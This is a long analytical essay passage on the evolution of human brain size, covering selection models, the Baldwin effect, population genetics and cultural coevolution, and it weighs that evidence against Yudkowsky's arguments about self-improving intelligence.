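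Competition did not produce human proportions either. Under some conditions it led to larger brains, but in bodies that were too small. Under others it set off an arms race in which brain size rose and fell in cycles or collapsed. In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) explains that rivals become more skilled too, so each gain in skill brings less extra energy, whereas natural challenges do not get harder in response. The simulation results count against Yudkowsky's suggestion that competition among hominids increased the pressure for better brains, but only for competition over food. The model leaves out competition for mates because the simulated females reproduce without them.

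Brains of human size also required weakly diminishing returns to learning, meaning that someone who already had many skills could still gain a good deal by learning more. The best fits for *Homo habilis*, *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus* had strongly diminishing returns, while those for *Homo heidelbergensis*, the Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had weakly diminishing ones. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may explain this difference, because a skilled individual can keep learning from what others know. McElreath points out that they did not model culture itself, and that some results are sensitive to exactly how skill turns into reproduction.

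This matters for Yudkowsky's inference because adult skill in the model is proportional to brain size, with the same constant for every species of *Homo*. Brains more than double in size, but a given amount of brain can hold no more skill than before. Only the challenges and the returns to learning change. If something similar happened to the hominids, the growth of their brains is not evidence of better wiring.

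The model's success is weaker evidence than the close match suggests. For each species, the researchers adjusted three numbers, which set the mixture of challenges, to fit two measurements, adult brain size and adult body size. The timing of childhood and adolescence is a better test, and the 2018 version got most of it right for *Homo sapiens*. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) also compared the model with fossils from intermediate stages of human evolution, and some of the results were unrealistic. On the modelled path to *Homo habilis*, brain size swung between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settled.

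In González-Forero's 2024 version, brains grow as a by-product of selection on egg-producing follicles. The apparent lack of a fitness return on thinking follows largely from how the model defines fitness. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on the follicles, so nothing else can be under direct selection. A larger brain can still help by bringing in energy that supports more follicles, and Yudkowsky would count that as a fitness return.

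The 2024 version challenges the idea that a body settles where the returns on energy are equal. Genes in the model control how much an individual invests in each tissue at each age, and development links these investments, so selection cannot adjust adult brain size separately. Evolution in the model stops where a slightly smaller brain would raise fitness. A species can therefore be in equilibrium with a brain that is somewhat too large, so we cannot simply infer the marginal return on thinking from brain size.

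### Neanderthals and childbirth

A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, which may limit brain size regardless of the returns to thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that this adequately explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size. He doubts that ordinary human heads are already at the limit, because many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived giving birth to them.

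His other evidence is the size of Neanderthal brains. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cm³ for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. The average for all Neanderthals is lower, at 1,415 cm³, but a group of ten, most of them late, averages 1,567 cm³. If childbirth allowed brains of that size in a close relative, it probably did not prevent larger brains in *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history. This inference depends on Neanderthal mothers having faced much the same constraints.

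The larger brains of late Neanderthals do not necessarily mean that they were more intelligent, or that thinking was generally more valuable to them. In the 2018 model, these larger brains result when 80% of the challenges in life are solitary and 20% are cooperative. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles find this consistent with evidence that modern humans built more complex social networks, but they know of no data that test the percentages.

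### Have human brains shrunk?

If brains have become smaller since the last ice age, humans may now be in the light-bulb situation. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* makes nearly that argument. It puts the decrease at 13% over roughly 20,000 years and proposes that symbolic thinking let the brain process only the essentials of what it takes in, so it could do without some tissue that uses a lot of energy. In the simple model, this is a rise in q with d above 1.

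DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, used 985 skulls and skull fragments from the last ten million years to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, slowed about 1.5 million years ago, and gave way to a decline only about 3,000 years ago. The margin of error for the last date runs from 1,000 to 5,000 years. Brains then shrank fifty times as fast as they had ever grown, which works out at about 11% in 3,000 years.

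DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on knowledge stored outside their heads and on decisions made by groups. They use ants to explore how life in large societies might reduce the need for individual brainpower. If they are right, thinking became less valuable to each individual (a fall in v), and that would not be evidence that a better design leads to a smaller brain.

Smaller bodies seem to explain only part of the decrease. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that people became about 5 kg lighter, which would account for a loss of 22 cm³ of brain, but the actual loss was more than five times as large. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* gives a similar loss of 100–150 cm³ over the last 10,000 years. But it argues that the earlier growth of hominid brains may have followed body size rather than intelligence.

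Other anthropologists reanalysed the same collection in 2022 and found no shrinkage at any time since the origin of *Homo sapiens*. They objected that most of the skulls are very recent and that few come from the period in which complex societies arose. Of the 985 specimens, 699 are from the last 12,000 years or so. The date of 3,000 years ago is therefore much less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests, and a theory about the rise of complex societies depends on that date.

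Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the reproductive benefit of larger brains may have levelled off recently, either because larger brains added less ability or because greater ability led to fewer additional offspring. He added that a smaller brain would not mean a less intelligent species. Confirmation that human brains have shrunk would weaken any claim that the benefits of larger brains still outweigh their drawbacks, but it would not show how hard it is to find a better brain design.

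### How fast brains could have grown

Within a population, the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. Tripling the average is therefore a change of ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 standard deviations. That growth took three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years, so brains grew by about 0.00009 standard deviations per generation, close to the net rate in Gingerich's skulls.

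Selection can change a trait much faster than that. In the earlier example of the breeder's equation, average brain size rose from 800 to 802 cm³ in one generation. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average, that is a gain of 0.025 standard deviations. At this rate brains would triple in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years, which is about 270 times as fast as they actually did.

This calculation ignores that selection uses up variation and that other parts of the body have to change along with the brain. Even if these problems made the change ten times slower, it would take only 110,000 years, less than 4% of the time available. Much weaker selection would slow it more. At the typical strength that Du and colleagues assumed in their study of hominid skulls, tripling brain size would take about 1.8 million years. But weak selection for larger brains means that the benefits of extra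 size barely exceeded the drawbacks, so this explanation also depends on the balance between them.

Brains can also shrink a lot. *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* concludes from the teeth and skull that the small-brained hominids of Flores probably descended from *Homo erectus* or a close relative. If so, their brains shrank by about half when a smaller body and brain suited life on the island better.

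The comparison of the 2018 model with fossils also fits this picture. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles changed the model's conditions suddenly, and the simulated brains on the path to *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals reached their final size within about 1.1 million years, sooner than in the fossil record. The conversion to years is rough, because nobody has calibrated the model's evolutionary speed. Still, one possible reason for the mismatch is that real conditions changed more gradually.

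The explanation that Du and colleagues prefer also implies that costs and benefits set the pace of brain growth. If they did, years are a poor measure of design effort. The slow growth then gives little support to people who expect intelligence to become exponentially harder to improve. Yudkowsky also can't use steady growth as evidence that improvements stayed easy to find. Gingerich found no simple explanation in the records of climate, other animals or hominid behaviour for the starts and stops in brain growth, so the costs and benefits are still largely unknown.

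### Size is easy to change and design is not

Yudkowsky answers that increasing brain size was not the difficult part of human evolution. He wrote that if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time, because strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He attributes most of the difference between the two to better algorithms. On this view, hominids spent most of the three million years acquiring changes in wiring that depended on one another, and brain size rose whenever a better design made a larger brain worth having. The rate calculation is then no objection, because it applies only to brain size, which selection could have increased quickly.

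This answer is plausible, and it fits what population genetics implies about changes that have to happen in order. But if it is right, brain size is a very indirect measure of progress in design. With d = 0.2, a 1.3-fold improvement in design triples the brain, while with d = 0.8, tripling it takes an 81-fold improvement. Nobody knows d for any hominid. Even if design caused all the growth, we could not tell from the skulls whether improvements in design sped up or slowed down over time.

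The 2018 model can't settle whether the brain's design improved, because it has no term for better wiring. It shows only that brains could have grown without such improvement if the circumstances of hominid life changed in the right way. Hominids may have caused some of those changes themselves. If the spread of learned skills made a larger brain more advantageous, then hominid ability was affecting selection on hominid brains, and selection was not a fully fixed optimizer.

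## Whether smarter hominids changed their own evolution

The formula for the gain in ability from new mutations shows where hominid ability could have affected the evolution of hominid brains. Dividing the formula by the length of a generation, T, gives:

gain in ability per year ≈ 2NUvg²/T

Here N is the size of the population, U is the number of beneficial mutations per individual, v is the selection pressure on ability, and g is the ability that a typical beneficial mutation adds. Hominids could have raised v by preferring clever mates or by becoming tougher rivals for one another, and they could have raised N by feeding more people. Learning could have raised U by making more mutations beneficial. A longer childhood would raise T and slow evolution down.

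A higher v or N lets selection do more each year, but mutations are still copying errors that spread only if they help their carriers soon. The search itself would improve only if errors became more likely to help, or if something preserved a variant because it could lead to a useful one later.

If smarter hominids sped up their own evolution, Yudkowsky would have a precedent for ability accelerating its own growth, but his argument would also be weakened because improvements would have become harder to find than they seem. In the power-law model, ability that grows in proportion to time implies linear returns (a = 1) if the optimizer was fixed. If ability also fed back with exponent b, the same steady growth implies a = 1/(1 + b). With b = 1, returns would have followed a square root, and a machine with the same returns would need a feedback exponent above 2 to blow up.

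### Choosing a mate

In December 2008 Yudkowsky complained on his blog about people who say that a self-improving AI would be nothing new because humanity is already improving itself. A reader, Tim Tyler, replied that he was one of those people. He thought Yudkowsky was ignoring sexual selection, the part of natural selection that works through competition for mates. Hominids had used their brains to choose partners, he said, so each generation's brains had helped to shape the next generation's.

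Yudkowsky imagined Jane Cavewoman falling in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will open the way for further useful mutations. He offered to hold this scenario up as an example of silliness if nobody else found it credible. Only a choice like Jane's would give evolution foresight, and no cavewoman ever made one. Yudkowsky said that sexual selection puts more pressure on particular traits, but "it doesn't change the stupid parts of evolution at all". It often makes evolution stupider, because it rewards traits that are useless except for attracting mates.

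Other readers mostly sided with Yudkowsky. One pointed out that a woman could choose only among the men who existed, and couldn't use her insight to make a much better one. She may not have been choosing for intelligence either, since a man could also succeed by being funny or by seeming faithful. Another recalled Richard Dawkins's account of birds whose females preferred males with large tails, until the males could barely fly away from predators. This reader allowed that there might be some kind of loop, but put its k below one.

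Tyler answered that choosers use induction, analogy and prediction, and that their choices affect their children's genes. Human brains had shaped dogs in the same way. Choosers also set tests. A woman who puts her suitors through a demanding courtship, for example, learns which of them are weakened by parasites. But he agreed that something new was coming, because evolution had so far had intelligent selection and the future would add intelligent design.

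After that concession, the two hardly disagreed about the facts. Tyler's claim is about v and how accurately choosers judge a mate's genes. Yudkowsky's reply is about the supply of mutations and the lack of foresight, and Tyler had not claimed that mate choice could change either. In the post they were arguing about, Yudkowsky had even suggested that sexual selection might have sped up the recent evolution of hominid brains. He counts selection pressure as part of optimization power, so on his own terms this would be some feedback from brains to the process that shaped them.

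The feedback may have been weak, because mate choice changes which genes become common only if some people leave fewer children as a result. If everyone finds a partner and all couples raise the same number of children, mate choice only affects who pairs with whom. Clever people may then pair with each other, which slightly increases the variation in the next generation that selection can act on.

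Tyler listed four signs of sexual selection: an organ that grows rapidly, grows to an extreme size, uses a lot of the body's resources and differs between the sexes. The human brain is large and uses a lot of resources, but it grew slowly, and women have large brains too. Another reader argued that survival alone could explain intelligence, since hunter-gatherers used more than a hundred kinds of traps and snares. So there is little evidence for sexual selection here, though nobody can rule it out, because mate choice leaves no fossils.

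Sexual selection could also raise v, even if the uses of intelligence stayed the same, through what biologists call runaway selection. Suppose some women prefer clever men. Their children tend to inherit both the father's cleverness and the mother's preference, so genes for the two tend to occur in the same people. When clever men have more children, the preference spreads too, and cleverness becomes a bigger advantage in attracting mates.

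Sexual selection for intelligence would distort the fitness returns that Yudkowsky tries to infer from the record. Suppose one unit of ability brings 1% more surviving children through better foraging and 4% more through attracting mates. If the foraging benefit disappeared, the total would fall only from 5% to 4%, and brains would keep growing almost as fast. The mating benefit need not shrink as everyone gets cleverer, because choosers compare suitors with one another. Growth would stop only when the energy demands and other drawbacks of a larger brain outweighed the extra children. A record of steady fitness returns would therefore be weak evidence of how useful each gain in ability was for other tasks.

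### Choosing with a goal

Animal breeders select with a goal, and they work with ordinary mutations. Researchers at the University of Alberta compared three kinds of meat chicken under the same conditions. Two came from flocks that nobody had bred selectively since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Average growth per year since the previous strain |
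|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | – |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 3.4% |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 3.2% |

The weight of the birds has a standard deviation of roughly 15% of the average, so this is a change of about 10 standard deviations in 48 years. Hominid brains took about 120,000 generations to change by 11 standard deviations. If breeders raise one generation a year, the chickens changed more than two thousand times as fast per generation.

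The breeders did this without improving mutation or recombination. A hen has about 120 offspring a year and a cock closer to 1,000, so breeders could be very selective about the parents of the next flock, which made S in the breeder's equation very large. They have had less success with cattle, since a cow may have only one calf a year.

This supports Tyler's claim that intelligent selection can be powerful, and shows that for a trait like body size, weak selection limits evolution more than blind mutation does. But breeders have advantages over Jane Cavewoman, because they can reject most candidates and keep to one goal for decades. Unlike her, they can also keep a bird that is worse now because they plan to cross it with another line later. Even so, they produced a bigger chicken with no new organ, since fifty generations are far too few to build one from a long series of dependent parts.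 The chickens also contributed nothing to the breeding methods, so there was no feedback loop.

Selecting hard for one trait can harm others. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that the muscles of modern meat chickens have outgrown their hearts and lungs. This can leave the birds short of oxygen and prone to fluid build-up in the abdomen. But *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions that fast growth does not inevitably cause heart failure.

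The chickens also show that steady progress can come shortly before a limit. Today's fast-growing birds reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in 34 or 35 days. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that birds growing at the apparent biological limit would reach that weight only 1.2 days sooner. That is less than two years of progress at the old pace, yet the table shows almost no slowdown before 2005. Yudkowsky sees little reason to expect a sharp rise in difficulty just past the human level. Someone looking at the chickens in 2005 would have had just as little reason to expect one in chicken breeding.

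### Learning and the Baldwin effect

Genes don't carry what parents have learned, but learning can still affect which genes spread. Suppose every generation has to learn the same useful behaviour. Individuals born with part of it learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. After many generations, the whole behaviour may become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

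Learning can help most with genes that are useful only alongside other genes. In the earlier example, variant B gave a 5% advantage to animals with variant A and did nothing for the rest. When only 1% of animals carried A, B had a 0.1% chance of fixation. Now suppose that animals without A can learn to do what A does, but having to learn it reduces their benefit from B to 4%. B then has an average advantage of about 4% from the start, and its chance of fixation rises to 8%.

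Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated organism had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one connection in a small neural network. A gene could be right, wrong, or open, and the organism set open connections by guessing. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks was useful, and a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none.

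The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could make up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. An organism with a wrong gene could never succeed, so only about three in the first generation had any chance. One with ten open genes had 1,024 possible combinations and a 62% chance of finding the right one. Organisms that succeeded were more likely to mate, especially if they needed few guesses. An organism born with all 20 genes right was 20 times as likely to mate as one that failed.

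In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations with learning, selection removed the wrong gene versions well before 50 generations had passed, and most organisms could then learn the good network quickly. In the simulations without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Learning helped because organisms that were nearly right could do better than the rest, so selection could improve the population gradually.

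However, many genes stayed open. An organism with five open genes needs about 32 guesses, and being born with the right settings would raise its fitness by only 3%. With two open genes, the gain would be less than half a percent. So as the organisms got better at learning, they gained less from having the answer in their genes.

Later work corrected both of the simulation's conclusions. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014), Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari showed that evolution can find the good network without learning. Their simulations started with half the genes right, and in 14 of 100 runs every organism came to carry the perfect combination. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break up the combination faster than it could spread. But a perfect organism mates about 20 times, and each mating has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing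 another perfect one, so it leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. That is enough for the combination to spread.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. To find out whether the learned behaviour becomes innate, they ran it until all the organisms were genetically identical. With the original starting mix of genes, the perfect combination took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimated the chance without learning at about one in ten million. Learning can therefore raise the odds enormously in this model, but the effect depends on the starting mix, and learning lowered the odds when open genes were rare.

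Easy learning also weakened the effect. With 20 genes, the best limit was about 250 guesses, and the chance of fixation fell as the limit rose above that. In a feedback from intelligence, better learners would therefore help evolution find good combinations of genes at first, but eventually they would learn so easily that selection no longer made the behaviour innate. According to *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, genetic change may not happen at all if learning is easy enough.

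Other simulations give mixed results. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which flexibility during life sped up evolution when fitness fell away sharply around the best design, but slowed it when fitness followed a bell curve. In *How learning can change the course of evolution*, simulated agents that could change only their actions through learning evolved innate ability faster than agents that couldn't learn, but those that could also improve their skill evolved that ability more slowly.

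Santos and colleagues knew of no clear evidence of the effect in nature. What hominids learned would have had to stay the same for a very long time, since 2,026 generations is about 50,000 years. That is possible for the simplest stone tools, which hardly changed for far longer, but nobody has shown that any part of toolmaking became innate in this way. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think that, even without learning, natural selection can usually improve a trait through small genetic changes that each raise fitness.

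The Baldwin effect comes closer to improving the evolutionary search than any other way hominid ability might have affected evolution. It can make a variant useful before the variants it works with exist, which reduces the problem of serial depth. But the learner doesn't choose the mutations, which are as random as before.

### Cleverer rivals

Rivals within a species get smarter together, whereas deer don't get smarter because their hunters do. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that social life consists largely of forming alliances, breaking them and seeing through others' bluffs, and that this led to an arms race in intelligence. Yudkowsky described human brains as adapted mostly to modelling and outwitting other humans.

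In a simple version, the number of surviving children is proportional to e^(k(I − M)), where I is someone's ability and M is the population average. One more unit of ability then raises fitness by a fraction of about k, however clever the population has become. This kind of rivalry keeps v from falling but doesn't make it rise. For v to rise, who gets food and mates would have to depend increasingly on contests of wits.

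There is also a limit to how far v can rise. If v doubles and people differ in ability as much as before, differences in ability explain four times as much of the variation in the number of surviving children. If they explained 1% of it to begin with, v could rise at most tenfold before they explained all of it. The thousandfold rise that Yudkowsky considered would be possible only if they explained no more than one millionth of it to begin with.

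Ability is only one of many sources of variation in fitness. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* that harmful mutations alone typically make two people differ in fitness by 15–40%. Luck, disease and accidents add further variation.

v could plausibly have increased by a factor of a few, but the evidence is mostly indirect. González-Forero and Gardner's model counts against rivalry over food, but not against rivalry over mates. Even a strong arms race would have made ability more valuable without making hominids any better at finding improvements to the brain.

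### More people, more mutations

If better tools and food support more people, the population size N rises, and so does the number of mutations per generation. This would be a reinvestment loop, but it would raise the rate of design effort without improving its quality.

The best-known evidence for this route is *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, which used 3.9 million known points of variation in the human genome. When a useful variant spreads quickly, it carries a long block of neighbouring DNA with it. Recombination gradually breaks up the block, so longer blocks point to more recent variants. Hawks and colleagues found too many recent variants for selection to have produced them at a constant rate. If selection had always produced them at the recent rate, there would be nearly 100 times as many common blocks as they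 observed, and an implausible number of adaptive differences between humans and chimpanzees.

Mattmiller (2007) reports Hawks's estimate that human evolution sped up a hundredfold over the past 5,000 years. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks attributes the speed-up to farming, cities and new diseases, which changed what selection favoured, and to larger populations, which supplied more useful mutations.

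Most of these mutations have not had time to change the species. In a population of 10 million, a variant with a 3% advantage takes about 540 generations, or more than 13,000 years, to reach half the population. Variants that arose in the past 5,000 years are mostly still rare unless their advantage is much larger than 3%. So a hundredfold rise in the number of variants that begin to spread has not yet produced a hundredfold rise in improvement.

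Ancient DNA lets researchers follow genetic variants over time instead of inferring their age from living people. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes an analysis of 15,836 ancient people from West Eurasia that Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues published in April 2026. They found that selection had changed the frequency of hundreds of variants over the past 10,000 years. *Humans Are Still Evolving* (Bassi, 2026) puts the number at nearly 500 and reports that selection favoured variants linked to red hair and less male-pattern baldness.

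The study also found that combinations of variants that predict test scores in living people became more common. The predictions are based on the test results of people today, which also depend on schooling and upbringing, so they don't measure how well ancient people could think. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* argues that the evidence counts against the racial theorists who now cite it. A change in frequency shows that selection was acting, but it doesn't show that population growth supplied the variant.

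Biologists call the competition between asexual lines clonal interference. Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher derived a formula for it in 2007, which bears out Yudkowsky's guess that speed rises with the logarithm of population size:

gain in fitness per generation ≈ s² × (2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U))/(ln(s/U))²

If each beneficial mutation gives a 1% advantage and one arises in every million births, raising the population from a million to a billion makes evolution only about 2.5 times as fast.

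Sexual reproduction reduces this interference, and Daniel Weissman and Nick Barton worked out in 2012 how much remains. Let K = 2NUs be the number of mutations that would reach fixation per generation if they did not interfere with one another. Let L be the average number of crossovers, the places where paired chromosomes swap segments, in making an egg or sperm. In humans L is about 35. Then:

fixations per generation ≈ K/(1 + 2K/L)

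With the same values of s and U, interference would halve the rate of adaptation only at around 900 million people. In a population of 10,000 or 100,000, interference makes almost no difference, so ten times as many people would evolve nearly ten times as fast. Yudkowsky's logarithm therefore fits bacteria much better than hominids. Matheson and colleagues found in simulations of whole genomes that harmful mutations slow adaptation further, because a useful mutation often has harmful neighbours on the same chromosome.

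Yudkowsky also correctly expected the speed to reach a maximum. At one copying error per hundred million letters, a population of a hundred million produces any given mutation about once per generation. Beyond that size, extra people mostly repeat mutations that others already carry.

This is the strongest case of feedback so far, but it came too late to explain the hominid record. The evidence of acceleration covers the last 40,000 years, and human brains had reached their modern size before then. Early hominid populations were small, and nobody has shown that these populations grew as intelligence increased.

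### Longer generations

Big brains take a long time to grow and train, so smarter hominids probably had their children later. If the average age of parents rose from 20 to 27, evolution would be 26% slower per year if nothing else changed. Older parents pass on more new mutations, which makes up for part of the loss, but each useful mutation still takes the same number of generations to spread.

*Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* lists long generations, small populations and a limited supply of new mutations among the things that slow human adaptation. It also describes how mixing between separate populations can speed adaptation up, because a useful variant from one can be common in the combined population from the start. A variant with a 3% advantage takes about 73 generations to go from 10% of the population to half, compared with 437 if it starts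 as a single copy among 500,000 people. Hominids who travelled further may have mixed more, but this effect is even harder to measure than the delay from longer childhoods.

### Choosing embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilizes several eggs, reads the DNA of each embryo and implants the one with the best genetic score. Mutation and recombination are unchanged, and the parents still choose only among the embryos that chance produces. But the choice now depends on knowledge of the genes themselves, and smarter researchers could improve that knowledge.

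For a trait such as IQ, where the standard deviation is 15 points, the expected gain is:

gain ≈ i × 15 × √(p/2)

Here i is how many standard deviations above average the best embryo is likely to be, and p is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less genetically than unrelated people do. For the best of ten embryos, i is 1.54, so a score that predicts 5% of the variation would add about 3.7 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would add only about 6. If the score captured all the genetic influence on a trait with a heritability of one half, the best of ten would gain about 11.5 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because genetic scores for test results usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

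If children selected in this way grew up to build better genetic scores, p would rise and the next generation would gain more. Ability would then improve the selection of genes for ability, which no hominid's choice of mate could do. If researchers could also write new variants, they would no longer depend on lucky copying errors and could insert several variants that are useful only together. This would improve the search itself in the way that Yudkowsky said sexual selection never could.

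During the 2008 exchange, a reader asked whether a person who changed the genes that control how brains are built would be in the same class as an AI that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because people understand so little about how genes affect the brain and because the brain is such a messy starting point. Each round would also take 18 years while the children grew up. He still thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have a huge effect on society, though he would not call it an intelligence explosion.

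Another reader thought the 18 years hardly mattered if each generation gained, say, 5% in insight, because the gains would compound. At that rate insight doubles about every 14 generations, which takes about 256 years if a generation is 18 years and 355 if it is 25. Larger gains would shorten the doubling time, but there would still be no blow-up as long as each generation took a fixed time.

Technicians might one day grow eggs and sperm from the cells of embryos, and so run several rounds of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Each generation of children would then gain much more. But the children would still need about two decades before they could improve the method, so the loop would be no faster. Yudkowsky thought humanity would probably take this path if computers did not exist, but he expected computers to change everything long before ten more human generations had passed.

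## Whether culture was a reinvestment loop

Besides evolving by natural selection, hominids improved themselves by finding better ways to hunt, cook and make tools, and teaching these to one another. Unlike natural selection, this process depends directly on the participants' abilities, because someone has to invent each method and someone else has to learn it. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture when know-how builds up over generations until nobody could have worked it out alone. Cumulative culture is the strongest challenge to the claim that natural selection was a fixed optimizer, because hominid abilities may have changed how hominid brains evolved.

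### How know-how could enlarge brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes such a feedback loop in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Suppose a group knows how to track animals, make fire and remove the poison from roots. Children who learn these skills quickly and accurately will probably raise more children of their own, so genes that help people learn from others spread. Better learners keep more of what their elders knew and add more to it, so the next generation has more to learn and a talent for learning becomes even more valuable. This is an example of gene–culture coevolution, in which learned practices change which genes selection favours, and those genes change what people can learn.

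In the formula for the gain in ability from new mutations, culture would raise v, the fitness value of ability. It would also raise N, the population size, if know-how helped feed more people. Culture would have increased the supply of design effort without giving genetic evolution any foresight.

Henrich also has to explain why other clever animals never started this process. A large brain is of limited use to an animal that learns everything alone, and a talent for copying is useless if nobody nearby knows anything worth copying. He suggests that living on the ground helped hominids overcome this obstacle by freeing their hands, letting them find tools that others had left behind, and pushing them into larger groups for protection from predators. Pair bonds may then have given slow-growing children more relatives to feed and teach them. Henrich calls this part of the story speculative.

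With Henrich as a co-author, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a simulation of the feedback. Their hypothesis is that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whether animals discover it alone or learn it from others. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn from others, and its knowledge can never exceed its brain size. Every generation goes through four stages:

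1. **Birth.** Groups that know more can support more members, and individuals who know more than their neighbours tend to have more offspring.
2. **Learning.** The young learn from a parent or by trial and error. They may then learn again, either alone or from other adults in the group.
3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group.
4. **Survival.** The risk of death rises with the square of brain size, and knowledge reduces it.

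With the value of knowledge set at a middling level, a brain of size 50 carries a 25% risk of death when empty and 9% when full, while a full brain of size 10 carries only 0.4%. Survival alone therefore never favours a larger brain in this model. Larger brains spread because they can hold knowledge that leads to more births.

Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years, under many different settings. Most settings produced animals that relied mainly on trial and error. A few produced a take-off, in which brains, groups and knowledge grew together. The researchers counted culture as cumulative once an individual alone had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering what the average group member knew.

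Accurate copying mattered most. If everyone learned from others at the start, large brains evolved under a wide range of settings once learners kept more than 85% of what their teachers knew. If everyone started out learning alone, which is more realistic, learners had to keep nearly 100%.

A simpler calculation suggests why accuracy matters so much. Suppose each generation keeps a share τ of what the last one knew and discovers an amount x for itself. Knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries:

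K = x/(1 − τ)

The stock of knowledge levels off at twice what one generation can discover when τ is 0.5, at ten times when τ is 0.9, and at a hundred times when τ is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it never levels off.

The take-off also required ancestors who were good at learning alone, because copiers need something to copy. Their environment had to be one where knowledge greatly improved survival. A take-off was most likely when knowledgeable individuals had only slightly more offspring than others. When they had many more, populations quickly evolved larger brains but lost the variation in social learning that a take-off needed, and often died out. So a higher v does not always strengthen the loop.

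In nearly all runs, brain size had almost stopped changing by the end, because the disadvantages of a large brain increase steeply with its size. In this model, the feedback moves a species to a new level and then weakens, so a reinvestment loop need not accelerate forever.

To test the model, Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the result of each run as a species and compared correlations across these species with those across real primate species.

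| Correlation between | Simulated species that mostly learn from others | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

Every correlation among the social learners has the same sign as in primates, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. To imitate field counts of social learning, the researchers multiplied each species' tendency to learn from others by its group size. Among social learners, this product correlates with group size at 0.98, so the first two rows are nearly the same test. The primate figure of 0.69 also falls to 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry. And the model's juvenile period is closer to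 adolescence, which few other species have.

Comparisons between living primates can't show what happened in the human line either. Rivalry could also have produced a runaway process. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) tested the rivalry and cultural explanations in a game with young children. The children kept copying an adult they had watched, even when they could have used the information to win more stickers. This fits the cultural explanation, though children in a modern culture are a poor guide to what selection favoured a million years ago. The two explanations are also compatible. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) points out that cultural feedback can work through any demanding skill that people learn from others and that helps them reproduce, which could include outwitting rivals.

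### Pope's estimate of the speed of culture

Pope uses culture to explain why human capabilities grew so suddenly. Once humans could pass on a useful share of their learning before they died, knowledge accumulated at a speed that depended on brains instead of genes. His estimate of the difference has three steps:

1. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
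2. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes part of the lasting culture, that is equivalent to about 120,000 updates.
3. Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

Pope describes these assumptions as conservative and thinks a brain update probably accumulates more information than an evolutionary one. But the two kinds of update are hard to compare. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people store about a billion bits in long-term memory over a lifetime. One part in 10,000 of that is 100,000 bits. In MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, a genome with a million genes gains at most about a thousand bits per generation. At that rate, culture would be only a hundred times faster than evolution. Under Worden's limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, it would be more than 100,000 times faster.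 Some memories and genes are also more useful than others.

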